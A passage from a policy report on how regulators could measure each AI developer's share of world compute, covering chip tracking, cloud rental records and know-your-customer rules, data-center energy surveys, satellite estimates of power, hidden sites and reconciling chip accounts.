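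This is one politician's recollection of private talks, and Foster has a stake in the bill. But he is a physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed that the technology was readily available. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the change as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

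Tracking is therefore better described as untested than as infeasible. Until November, only customers who wanted Fleet Intelligence installed it, and they presumably had the least to hide. Their use of it provides little evidence of how well the software would resist an owner who was trying to fool it.

Critics also worry that a system that reports on chips from inside a data center could give attackers a new way in, and that foreign buyers may suspect it of doing more than reporting a location. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025. Nvidia responded that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches" (ways to disable a chip remotely) and argued against adding either.

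Foster first planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to CSIS, a later draft of the Act avoided anything that suggested a mandatory kill switch and banned features that would weaken cybersecurity. Timed replies need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and they don't expose the data a chip is processing. But they add software to maintain and keys to protect, so outside specialists should test any system before a government makes it compulsory.

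Distrust could also send buyers to Huawei, even if the software were safe. This would hurt Nvidia's sales and make shares harder to measure, because compute would move to chips that neither a Western registry nor the Act would cover. The effect is probably limited while Huawei's chips remain slower and scarcer.

### Chips at home and chips on loan

The Act applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. Epoch estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, so perfect enforcement would cover at most 28%. The actual share would be lower, because Chinese factories made part of that 28% and many of the other chips left the United States before the Act existed.

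That boundary is sensible for a law against smuggling but poor for a cap on companies, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own more compute than anyone else and probably keep most of it in the United States. A regulator checking their declarations would need a separate domestic rule, though the same landmark servers and inspection methods would work.

Timed replies also cannot find a chip that nobody has registered. They could help expose the common trick of registering a hyperscaler's chips to a small partner company. If chips registered to the partner turned up on the hyperscaler's campus, the regulator could ask who really owned them. Timed replies are too coarse to identify the building, so an inspector or fleet software would have to do that.

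Even a chip's exact address does not show who is using it. If a Chinese developer rents GPUs in Johor through the cloud, the GPUs will reply to the server in Singapore within a few milliseconds and pass every location check, just as they would if OpenAI rented them.

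## Use cloud records to find who rents

Cloud companies' records are the best evidence of who rents a chip. A chip registry records owners, so an entry changes when a chip is sold but not when it is leased. *Anthropic secures US$35 billion private loan package backed by Broadcom* (Chang, 2026) reported that Anthropic had borrowed the money to rent TPUs. A registry would list those TPUs under their owner, and Anthropic's name would appear only in the rental contract.

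The size of the loan is a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic gets, because the amount also depends on how long the rental lasts. At $1.20 per H100e-hour, roughly what Anthropic may have paid in 2025, the $35 billion would rent 3.3 million H100e for one year or about 670,000 for five. Knowing which is closer would require seeing the contract.

### What cloud companies already record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how "compute providers" could help regulators oversee AI. The term covers both cloud companies and firms that run large data centers for their own use. The paper rates record keeping as highly feasible because providers already collect data on customers and usage to send bills, manage capacity and comply with the law.

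| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | How many chips a customer may use, and for how long | Late delivery |
| Reserved capacity | Chips held for a customer, busy or idle | Chips rented by the hour without a reservation |
| Billed chip-hours | How much chip time a customer paid for | Capacity included in a flat fee |
| Customer identity | The company that signed, and its ultimate parent | Anyone to whom that company re-rents the chips |

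Heim and colleagues also discuss "compute accounting", which estimates how many operations a job has used. Governments would need these estimates to enforce a limit on training runs. To enforce a share cap, they need to know only which type of chip a customer held and for how many hours, so the provider does not have to examine what the chips were doing.

### From chip-hours to average H100e

A chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour. Converting a quarter's bills to an average holding takes one line:

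average H100e = sum of (chip-hours × H100e per chip) ÷ hours in the quarter

A hypothetical developer rents from three cloud companies from October through December, a period of 2,208 hours. Cloud A supplies 400,000 H200s for the whole quarter. Cloud B supplies 600,000 B200s in GB200 cabinets, but only from November 15. Cloud C rents out Trainium2 chips by the hour.

| Provider | Chip-hours (millions) | H100e per chip | H100e-hours (millions) |
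|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 883 | 1.00 | 883 |
| Cloud B | 677 | 2.53 | 1,712 |
| Cloud C | 500 | 0.66 | 330 |
| Total | | | 2,925 |

Dividing 2,925 million by 2,208 gives an average of about 1.32 million H100e. But the developer has about 2.07 million by December 31, because all of Cloud B's chips are available by then.

Suppose the world's running compute averages 37 million H100e over the quarter and reaches 42 million by the end. The developer's share is 3.6% on average but 4.9% on the last day. Using the average stops a company from lowering its reported share by lending out its chips on the reporting date, but it also means the regulator will take longer to notice a real expansion. The regulator should collect both figures and divide each by a world total for the same period.

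Bills must be converted to chip-hours before they go into this formula. Cloud companies often charge by the server, and an hour on a server with eight GPUs is eight chip-hours. Customers who use a ready-made model usually pay for the amount of text it processes, so their bills don't record hours of chip use. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider. Counting this use toward a share cap would require the cloud company's internal records of which chips ran the models.

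### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers and keep records of who they are. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government apply similar rules to compute providers. Their proposal would cover customers above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust as frontier AI changed. A year later, Heim and colleagues developed the idea and pointed out that there are far fewer providers able to supply compute on this scale than there are banks.

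They target customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. At August 2025 rents of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, $10 million would have rented about 3,000 H100e for a quarter. A threshold for a share cap should be a fixed amount of computing power, because a fixed dollar amount would correspond to less compute whenever rents rose.

Heim and colleagues think identity checks are likely to be feasible if they are rigorous and focus on large customers. For a share cap, the provider would need to trace each customer to its ultimate parent, because a registered company name is of little use without knowing which group the company belongs to.

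Under this proposal, providers would keep most of the data they collect. Regulators could request high-level usage figures, while detailed records would stay confidential unless an investigation or court case required them. Some events, such as a very large training run, might trigger an automatic report.

A share cap would need more frequent but less detailed reports. Each quarter, a provider could report a customer's identity, ultimate parent, average H100e, H100e on the quarter's last day, and lease end date. The customer's code, data, models and rental price could stay private.

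### Rules in the United States

American rules on cloud customers have mostly concerned foreigners. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would also have applied to foreign resellers of American cloud services. Providers would have collected details such as customers' names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

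President Trump revoked the order a year later. The proposal also relied on a January 2021 order, so the revocation did not end it automatically, but no final rule appears to have followed.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have provided little of the information needed for a share cap. A foreign company that rented 500,000 chips to run an existing model would have had to identify itself, but the rental would not have been reported, because the reporting duty covered only training. The rule would also have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest known renters, because they are American. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the records to domestic customers.

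Congress has been considering a different approach. The bill in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, letting the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licenses for it and penalize violations. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), this power would depend on a finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on January 12.

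Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The legislation was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), and does not appear to have become law since.

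BIS has meanwhile restricted some rentals by regulating the chips. Its November 2026 rule covers data centers that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows but does not wholly reverse the bureau's old position that cloud access is not an export.

A data center can also come under the rule after it has received its chips. Morrison Foerster explains that switching from permitted customers to restricted ones counts as a change of use. Data centers that were already serving restricted customers when the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

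Under the rule, data centers and chip exporters are also expected to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, according to Johnson. A share cap requires the same check, but for every large customer. The November rule relies on licenses and due diligence, so much of the information will presumably stay in company files.

Two narrower measures have similar limits. According to the Federal Register, the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China also requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorized remote users. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These voluntary reports would not show any actor's total compute.

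### The EU and China

The EU collects information about AI models and data centers, but does not appear to require reports on how much AI compute each cloud customer rents. Its AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A separate EU rule, which Heim and colleagues cite, requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT capacity to report their energy performance. The owner or operator must file this report, so it might not name a developer that rents the whole data center.

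China has more experience with identity checks. Its cybersecurity law requires many online services to register users under their real names, and the big Chinese cloud companies verify customers before renting them servers on the mainland. Chinese regulators could probably use these records to add up how much each customer rents, but no public rule seems to require this.

### Resellers, shell companies and split accounts

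A cloud company knows whom it bills, which may not be the company that uses the chips. If Cloud A rents 300,000 H100e to a reseller and the reseller rents them to a developer, Cloud A's records will show only the reseller. The reseller needs the same reporting duty as Cloud A so that the regulator can find the last customer in the chain.

Intermediaries can be large enough to distort estimates of an actor's share. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose data centers allegedly held fewer chips than it had ordered. If all $12 billion were spent on GB200 cabinets at Epoch AI's average price for servers and networks, it would buy about 560,000 H100e, or 1% of the total projected for the end of 2026.

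Splitting a fleet into many small accounts is a less serious problem. If each provider reports every corporate group that rents at least 3,000 H100e from it, a developer that stays just below the threshold at 30 providers could hide at most 90,000 H100e, about 0.2% of the 42 million running in the example. Hiding the example developer's average of 1.32 million H100e this way would take about 440 accounts that nobody linked.

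A few large shell companies would be much easier to run than many small ones. Each could report its rentals in full under a false owner, so no reporting threshold would reveal them. Providers would have to look for connections between the companies, such as a shared source of payment, the same engineers logging in, or heavy traffic between clusters that supposedly belong to different customers.

When an actor rents through larger accounts at several providers, someone has to add them up to find its total. Heim and colleagues call for standard reports that a regulator can combine across providers. Every report would need to use the same identifier for the same customer. The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that financial firms already use for companies, would be a sensible choice.

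### Chips that are idle, internal or out of reach

Reserved chips can sit idle for weeks. If Cloud A reported only the hours when its H200s were busy, and they were busy 70% of the time, the developer would appear to hold 280,000 of them instead of 400,000. The regulator should count every reserved hour because the customer could start using the chips at any moment.

This rule can count a chip twice, because some providers rent out idle reserved chips at a low price on the condition that they can take them back at short notice. The second renter's bill and the original reservation then cover the same hour. That hour should be assigned to the customer with the reservation, since the second renter has no right to keep the chip.

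A company's use of its own chips creates a different gap, because Google does not need to send DeepMind a bill. Heim and colleagues would not let a company escape their rules by describing its usage as internal. A regulator can find the internal total by subtraction:

internal use = running chips − chips rented to others

Subtracting the roughly 1.1 million H100e that Google rented out at the end of 2025 from its total of roughly 3.4 million leaves about 2.3 million, including any chips that nobody had rented. This method cannot separate DeepMind from the rest of Google, and it gives Google an incentive to exaggerate its rentals. Matching each rental to the customer's own declaration would make exaggeration harder.

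*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes similar bookkeeping for a treaty that limits training runs. A data center would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would check whether the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors could apply the same test to a share cap without asking what the chips were used for. If a data center has 100,000 H100e and can account for 94,000, an unreported tenant could be using at most the remaining 6,000.

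The regulator may not have records from providers in countries without the rule. Suppose the available records show that a developer uses 12% of the world's running compute, and providers that do not report own another 10%. The developer's true share could be anywhere from 12% to 22%, so the regulator could not rule out a breach of a 20% cap. Requiring the developer to declare its foreign leases would help, but it could hide a lease by leaving it out of the declaration.

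Heim and colleagues expect some customers to move to places with weaker oversight unless several countries adopt the rules together. They also warn that the rules could hurt American providers' sales abroad, including to foreign governments. The largest developers are less likely to move, because few providers can offer hundreds of thousands of chips and most of those are American.

### Privacy and trade secrets

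A threshold of 3,000 H100e would pose little risk to individuals, since only companies and governments rent on that scale. Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect people and usually place fewer limits on data about companies. But they warn that governments could misuse new reporting powers. A law could allow the reports to be used only for measuring compute shares and forbid other agencies from using them.

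Trade secrets are a stronger objection, as they are for a chip registry. Rental records would also reveal when a developer will need a new lease, which cloud companies could use in negotiations. Some cloud companies compete directly with their customers. Anthropic, for example, rents from both Google and Amazon, and would not want Google to learn what it rents from Amazon.

Providers could therefore report to a neutral body, much as companies give confidential figures to a national statistics office. The body would combine the reports and tell the regulator each customer's total, without passing anything back to the providers.

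The body could calculate a total without seeing how much each provider supplied. Suppose three providers rent a developer 400,000, 780,000 and 150,000 H100e. The body secretly picks a random number, such as 5 million, and sends it to the first provider, which adds 400,000 and passes 5.4 million to the second. The second adds 780,000 and passes 6.18 million to the third, which adds 150,000 and returns 6.33 million to the body. The body then subtracts 5 million to get 1.33 million. No provider sees another's figure, provided that nobody colludes.

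With that much secrecy, the body could not tell which provider had misreported if the total looked wrong, so inspectors would still need the right to examine individual bills. It would be simpler to let the body see the reports and restrict what it publishes.

If the body published totals for groups of companies, each company in a group of two could subtract its own compute from the total and learn the other's. The body could instead publish whether each company was above or below the cap, and give the exact figure only to the regulator and the company concerned.

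## Read data-center reports and satellite images

A company can leave a data center out of its declarations, but the building still needs electricity and cooling, and the equipment for both is usually visible in satellite images. Evidence about buildings is therefore a good check on chip registries and cloud records, which depend on companies reporting honestly. Governments already collect some of this evidence, mainly to manage electricity and water supplies, and outside observers can gather more without anyone's permission.

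### The EU's energy reports

The EU has the most developed reporting scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to every data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. By May 15 each year, the operator must send a European database the previous calendar year's information on the site's owner, operator and location, its installed IT power, its energy and water consumption, and its server capacity. The Commission can see every report and each member state can see those from its own territory, but the public can see only national and EU-wide totals.

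The figure for server capacity is a score from a general server benchmark, not the measure of AI compute that a share cap needs. Operators may look up the score by the part number of the server's CPU, so a server with eight GPUs could get the same score as one with none. The regulation doesn't require operators to report the number or type of AI chips.

Installed IT power is more useful, but the operator reports a weighted average if it changes during the year. If a data center had 100 MW of equipment until the end of June and 300 MW afterwards, the operator would report about 200 MW, a third less than the data center had on December 31. The report also lists the data center's owner, who may not own the servers. In a colocation data center, customers install their own machines, and the operator may collect their figures through an anonymous internal system.

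Converting power figures to H100e requires knowing how much of the equipment is for AI. The European Data Centre Association counted 14,784 MW of IT capacity in Europe in 2025, according to Enlit World's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. Europe would have about 1.8 million H100e if a tenth of that capacity ran Nvidia's GB200 cabinets and the rest had no AI chips, or 5.4 million if three-tenths ran them.

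Compliance was poor at first. About 770 data centers, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The share of total power covered could be higher or lower, depending on whether the largest sites reported.

The Commission has since drafted an efficiency label for data centers, which the law firm Philip Lee expects operators to need from August 2027. The draft would be of little use for a share cap. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the draft for ignoring the efficiency of the IT equipment.

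### American surveys

The United States has no national equivalent yet. The main national estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) models electricity use from equipment shipments instead of reports from individual sites. The laboratory also defines data centers very broadly. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) notes that the 2024 edition included telecom sites and small businesses' server rooms.

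In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center. EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter that the topics included annual electricity consumption, on-site power generation and "server metrics", and that it needed the pilots to design a mandatory survey. An earlier letter from Warren's office had asked for hourly and peak consumption as well. Peak consumption would be the most useful of these for a share cap because it is closest to a site's capacity.

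EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27, 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover data centers designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, and EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. The first survey, in 2027, would ask about 2026. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether answering would be mandatory.

EIA estimates the total burden at 12,200 hours, or about $830 per response. Asking about the number and model of AI chips too would probably cost little more. But EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, which bars agencies from using a company's individual answers for enforcement. A regulator could use the survey to improve its estimate of the world total but could not cite it in a ruling against a company.

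Grid operators may soon have better records of large sites. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that US federal regulators have approved a proposal that requires utilities to list customers above 50 MW in a register of large loads. It also reports that Congress passed an act on December 1 that directs EIA to add computing sites to its utility survey, Form 861. If 50 MW is the power of the whole building, the site could run about 43,000 H100e in GB200 cabinets, less than 0.1% of the world total projected for the end of 2026. The register would therefore include nearly every site large enough to affect a ruling, unless the site generated its own power.

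State laws provide some additional information. Texas's Senate Bill 6 of 2025 requires new customers of about 75 MW or more to give utilities details of their backup generators. California's Senate Bill 53, from the same year, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks but not an inventory of chips. State agencies can also struggle to get answers from companies. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of companies responded to a state agency.

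### The cluster-reporting rule

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies to notify it each quarter if they had acquired, or planned to acquire within six months, an AI computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (about 50,000 H100s). Machines would have counted as one cluster only if a network faster than 300 gigabits per second linked them. The department would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days.

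The rule was meant to carry out Executive Order 14110. The order's figure for total computing power would have been more useful than megawatts because using it doesn't require guessing about the chips. But a company with ten separate clusters of 45,000 H100e each would have had nothing to report. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule after President Trump revoked the order.

| Scheme | Who reports | How often | Who sees a site's figures | AI chips |
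|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reports | Data centers with 500 kW or more | Yearly | The Commission and the host country | Not included |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | US data centers with 1 MW or more | Yearly | EIA | Questions not yet public |
| Commerce Department rule (never final) | American companies with large clusters | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Total computing power |
| AI Diffusion rule (mostly repealed) | Companies approved to install chips abroad | Twice a year | BIS | Number at each site |

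Only the AI Diffusion rule required a chip count for each building, and no company ever had to file one. A regulator could get the missing information by adding three lines to the EU's form: how many AI chips of each type there were on December 31, who owns them, and which company has the right to use them.

### SpaceX's stock-market filing

Companies sometimes tell investors things they have not told any regulator. SpaceX's 2026 filing to go public gives a headline figure of about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power" for Colossus 1 and 2 together (*SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*).

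That total fits at least two fleet sizes. If "compute power" means the power of the servers alone, SpaceX had about 1.2 million H100e, and its latest expansion at Colossus 2 was roughly two-thirds complete. If it means the power of the whole buildings, the roughly 830,000 H100e running in April 2026 would account for the total at a PUE of 1.2.

The filing also gives chip counts for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the filing's description of the first cluster, which has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of compute power. That is 1,909 W per GPU, which is closer to each GPU's share of server power (1,833 W) than to its share with the network included (2,090 W). Epoch AI concludes that SpaceX's 210 MW figure is server power, and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power.

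Comparisons also need to cover the same buildings. The glossary in SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) defines Colossus 2 as its data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, so an estimate that counts only the Memphis buildings could be too low.

A prospectus is better evidence than an executive's announcement because investors can sue over false statements in it. But a company writes one when it wants to sell shares, which may not be when a regulator needs a figure, and private companies may never publish anything comparable.

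### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Outside observers start by locating the data center. Epoch AI learned from news reports that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched satellite images of the county until it found a large area of cleared land. The buildings there matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana that Epoch already knew. To tell a data center from a warehouse or factory, Epoch's researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation close together.

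Cooling equipment gives the best estimate of capacity from above, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features visible in the image, such as the number and diameter of its fans, using specifications for hundreds of cooling products.

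One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI used the number and size of the fans to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By a standard industry rule, that converts to about 212 MW, which differs from Epoch AI's figure by less than 1%.

Permits can fill gaps in the images. American data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, but some of the largest AI data centers now have much less backup. Permits also describe plans, which may change before construction.

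### Colossus 2, image by image

Epoch AI's record of Colossus 2 shows how the evidence builds up.

| Date | What the images show | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power in use |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 |
| September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW | 0 |
| October 2025 | Batteries in place and gas turbines connected | 239 MW |
| January 2026 | A large array of dry coolers almost complete | 239 MW |
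| April 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW | 946 MW |

Epoch AI took the power figures in the last column from SpaceX's filing and used the images mainly to work out when each cluster came online, so the column doesn't test the method independently. Comparing the cooling estimates with the filing is a fairer test. The September estimate was 16% below the 239 MW that came online the following month, and the June estimate was 10% below 946 MW.

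The images were most useful in January 2026, when Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's researchers could see only about 350 MW of cooling. The later filing supports their finding, since it implies that the site was using about 239 MW at the time. The cooling estimate was nearly 50% higher than that because SpaceX was installing coolers ahead of the next batch of chips. Counting cooling units is therefore better for disproving an exaggerated claim than for measuring what is running on a given day.

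### How large the errors are

According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts. In practice, the predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values. That range makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch adjusted the model after seeing some of those values. Its broader analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 500 MW probably has between about 360 and 700 MW.

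More evidence narrows the range of plausible power estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's power, based on sources including cooling equipment and chip counts. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The percentage error in a company's total power also shrinks when it has many sites. With ten equal sites and independent errors, the 80% range for the total is only about 11% either way. A mistake in the model would not average out. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch would have made the same mistake at every site with that equipment.

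Converting power to H100e adds further error because satellite images don't show which chips a site uses. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner's purchases and the date the site opened, but this inference becomes less reliable as owners replace old chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will grow from 237 to 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, while its compute grows from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e. Images of the cooling towers could reveal the 67% increase in power but not the 4.5-fold increase in compute.

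A company accused of breaching a cap would also challenge how the analysts read the satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately. A regulator would need a written procedure that a second team could follow without seeing the first team's answer.

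### How large a hidden data center could be

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's tracker covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The tracker concentrates on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, so most of the missing sites are probably not secret. Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

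The verification literature does not seem to agree on how large a data center could be and still stay hidden. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that large sites are hard to hide because they need massive chillers, but Aarne and Petrie's doubts about secret government sites remain. The draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100e is far too low to enforce with satellite images. Sixteen H100s draw about 23 kW, less than a four-thousandth of the 100 MW below which Epoch AI's coverage becomes sparser. Inspectors would have to rely on chip records and informants instead.

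A share cap can tolerate much larger gaps. One percent of the roughly 53 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 is 530,000 H100e, which would need about 440 MW of IT power in GB200 cabinets, nearly half of Colossus 2. A company could hardly build a single site of that size in secret, at least in a country with public permits and a free press.

Power would be the first problem for an actor trying to hide a data center. A site on the grid needs a large connection that the utility knows about. A site with its own turbines avoids the utility, but the turbines are visible and noisy, and neighbors may object. Even visible turbines can be hard to count. When civil rights and environmental groups sued over the turbines in Southaven that power Colossus 2, they believed there were 33. The state later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks data centers, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May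 2026. Some of the turbines may have arrived between the counts.

National electricity statistics would be too coarse to reveal a hidden data center in a large country. With ordinary overheads and utilization, a site with 440 MW of IT power would consume about 3.8 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.05% of China's electricity.

**Heat** is harder to avoid, even underground, because a hall that draws 100 MW must continuously release about 100 MW of heat. Thermal images can help show whether a site is running. But an operator could release the heat into a river, or put the hall beside a power station or an aluminum smelter, where its heat would attract less attention. Some ordinary designs are also hard to assess from images. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to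 become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

**Construction** on open ground is easy to follow because free satellite images are frequent and sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Converting an existing warehouse produces few of these signs. The new cooling equipment would still reveal the conversion, but only to someone who already had a reason to look at that warehouse.

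### Small, scattered and military sites

Splitting the chips among small sites is the most obvious way to avoid notice. An operator could put the same 530,000 H100e in 44 halls of 10 MW each, with about 66 GB200 cabinets per hall. From above, each hall could pass for an ordinary corporate data center. Distance between halls makes it harder to train one large model across them, but it doesn't matter for a share cap, which counts chips whether or not they work together.

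The operator would still need 44 power connections, and staff and suppliers who kept quiet. In the EU, each hall would be far above the 500 kW threshold for reporting energy use. An inspector could look through utility customers that draw 5 to 50 MW for those with no plausible business to explain the load. This would take far more work than scanning satellite images for a site like Colossus, and would wrongly flag many factories.

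The EU directive behind the energy reports also exempts data centers used exclusively for defense or civil protection, and few governments would publish permits for a secret military base. Satellites can still photograph the cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies presumably have sharper images than Epoch AI can buy. But a photograph of a building with 100 MW of cooling would not show whether it held AI chips or conventional computers, so its AI compute could be zero or, with GB200s, about 120,000 H100e.

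## Combine the records and rule on a breach

Satellite images can reveal a data center that nobody has declared, but not which chips are inside. A chip registry identifies the chips but omits any that nobody registered. A regulator can use each to check the other by keeping a running account for every company, much as a warehouse does for its goods:

opening stock + chips received − chips passed on − chips destroyed = closing stock

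In this hypothetical account for one quarter, each line has a second source that the company does not control.

| Line | H100e | Company's record | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 | Last quarter's declaration | Last quarter's inspection |
| Received | + 700,000 | Reported purchases | Suppliers' sales records |
| Passed on | − 100,000 | Reported sales | Buyers' reports |
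| Destroyed | − 20,000 | Scrapping reports | Officials' certificates |
| Expected closing stock | 2,580,000 | This quarter's declaration | Inspectors' samples, power and cooling |

If inspectors find only 2,540,000 H100e, the company has to explain the missing 40,000. It may have miscounted, sold chips without reporting the sale, or moved them to an undeclared site. The regulator should keep counting the missing chips as the company's until the company shows where they went. Otherwise, any company near its limit could stay under it by reporting chips as lost.

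A company can also hide chips while keeping its own accounts consistent. If it leaves 60,000 H100e out of its reported purchases and installs them in an undeclared building, the expected stock and the inspectors' count will both be 60,000 too low, so they will still match. Suppliers' records would reveal the missing chips, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let national authorities compare declared clusters with records of where manufacturers sent their chips. Power data would be too coarse to reveal them, since 60,000 H100e is only about 2% of this fleet.

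The same account works for the whole world, where every chip ever made should be in someone's stock or on a certificate of destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, drew up a rough version from Epoch AI's data. They found named owners for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e (which they call "chips"). Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million were with various other owners. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million of these, and they treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

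That limit is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI's figures for most owners come from the same sales total, so a mistake in that total would not show up as a discrepancy. Epoch AI also describes its work on the hyperscalers' shares as "an exercise in reconciliation". It raised its 2025 figures for Amazon and Google partly because the analysts' estimates fell short of what Nvidia had disclosed. Adjusting figures until they agree is a sensible way to make an estimate, but their agreement can't then be used to detect errors.

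Sales of memory and other components could provide a more independent check on both estimates and registries. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks how much of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory went to four chip designers in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. A regulator would need the suppliers' own delivery records, because multiplying an estimated number of chips by the parts in each would repeat any error in that estimate.

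### What nuclear inspectors do with a difference

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping that inspectors use to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium. Inspectors call the expected stock minus the measured stock "material unaccounted for". According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, the difference should be zero for items inspectors can count one by one, and any other result needs investigating. For bulk material such as powders and liquids, some difference is normal because every measurement contains an error.

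Registered chips can be counted individually, so even one missing serial number needs an explanation. Compute inferred from megawatts or revenue is an estimate, so a small discrepancy may just be measurement error. A regulator will have both kinds of evidence and should apply a different standard to each.

For bulk material, inspectors calculate the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error expected by chance. They usually raise an alarm when the difference exceeds two or three standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time at two standard errors and 0.1% at three. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* warns that the distribution can differ greatly from that curve if the operator has falsified its data, which makes inspection plans harder to evaluate.

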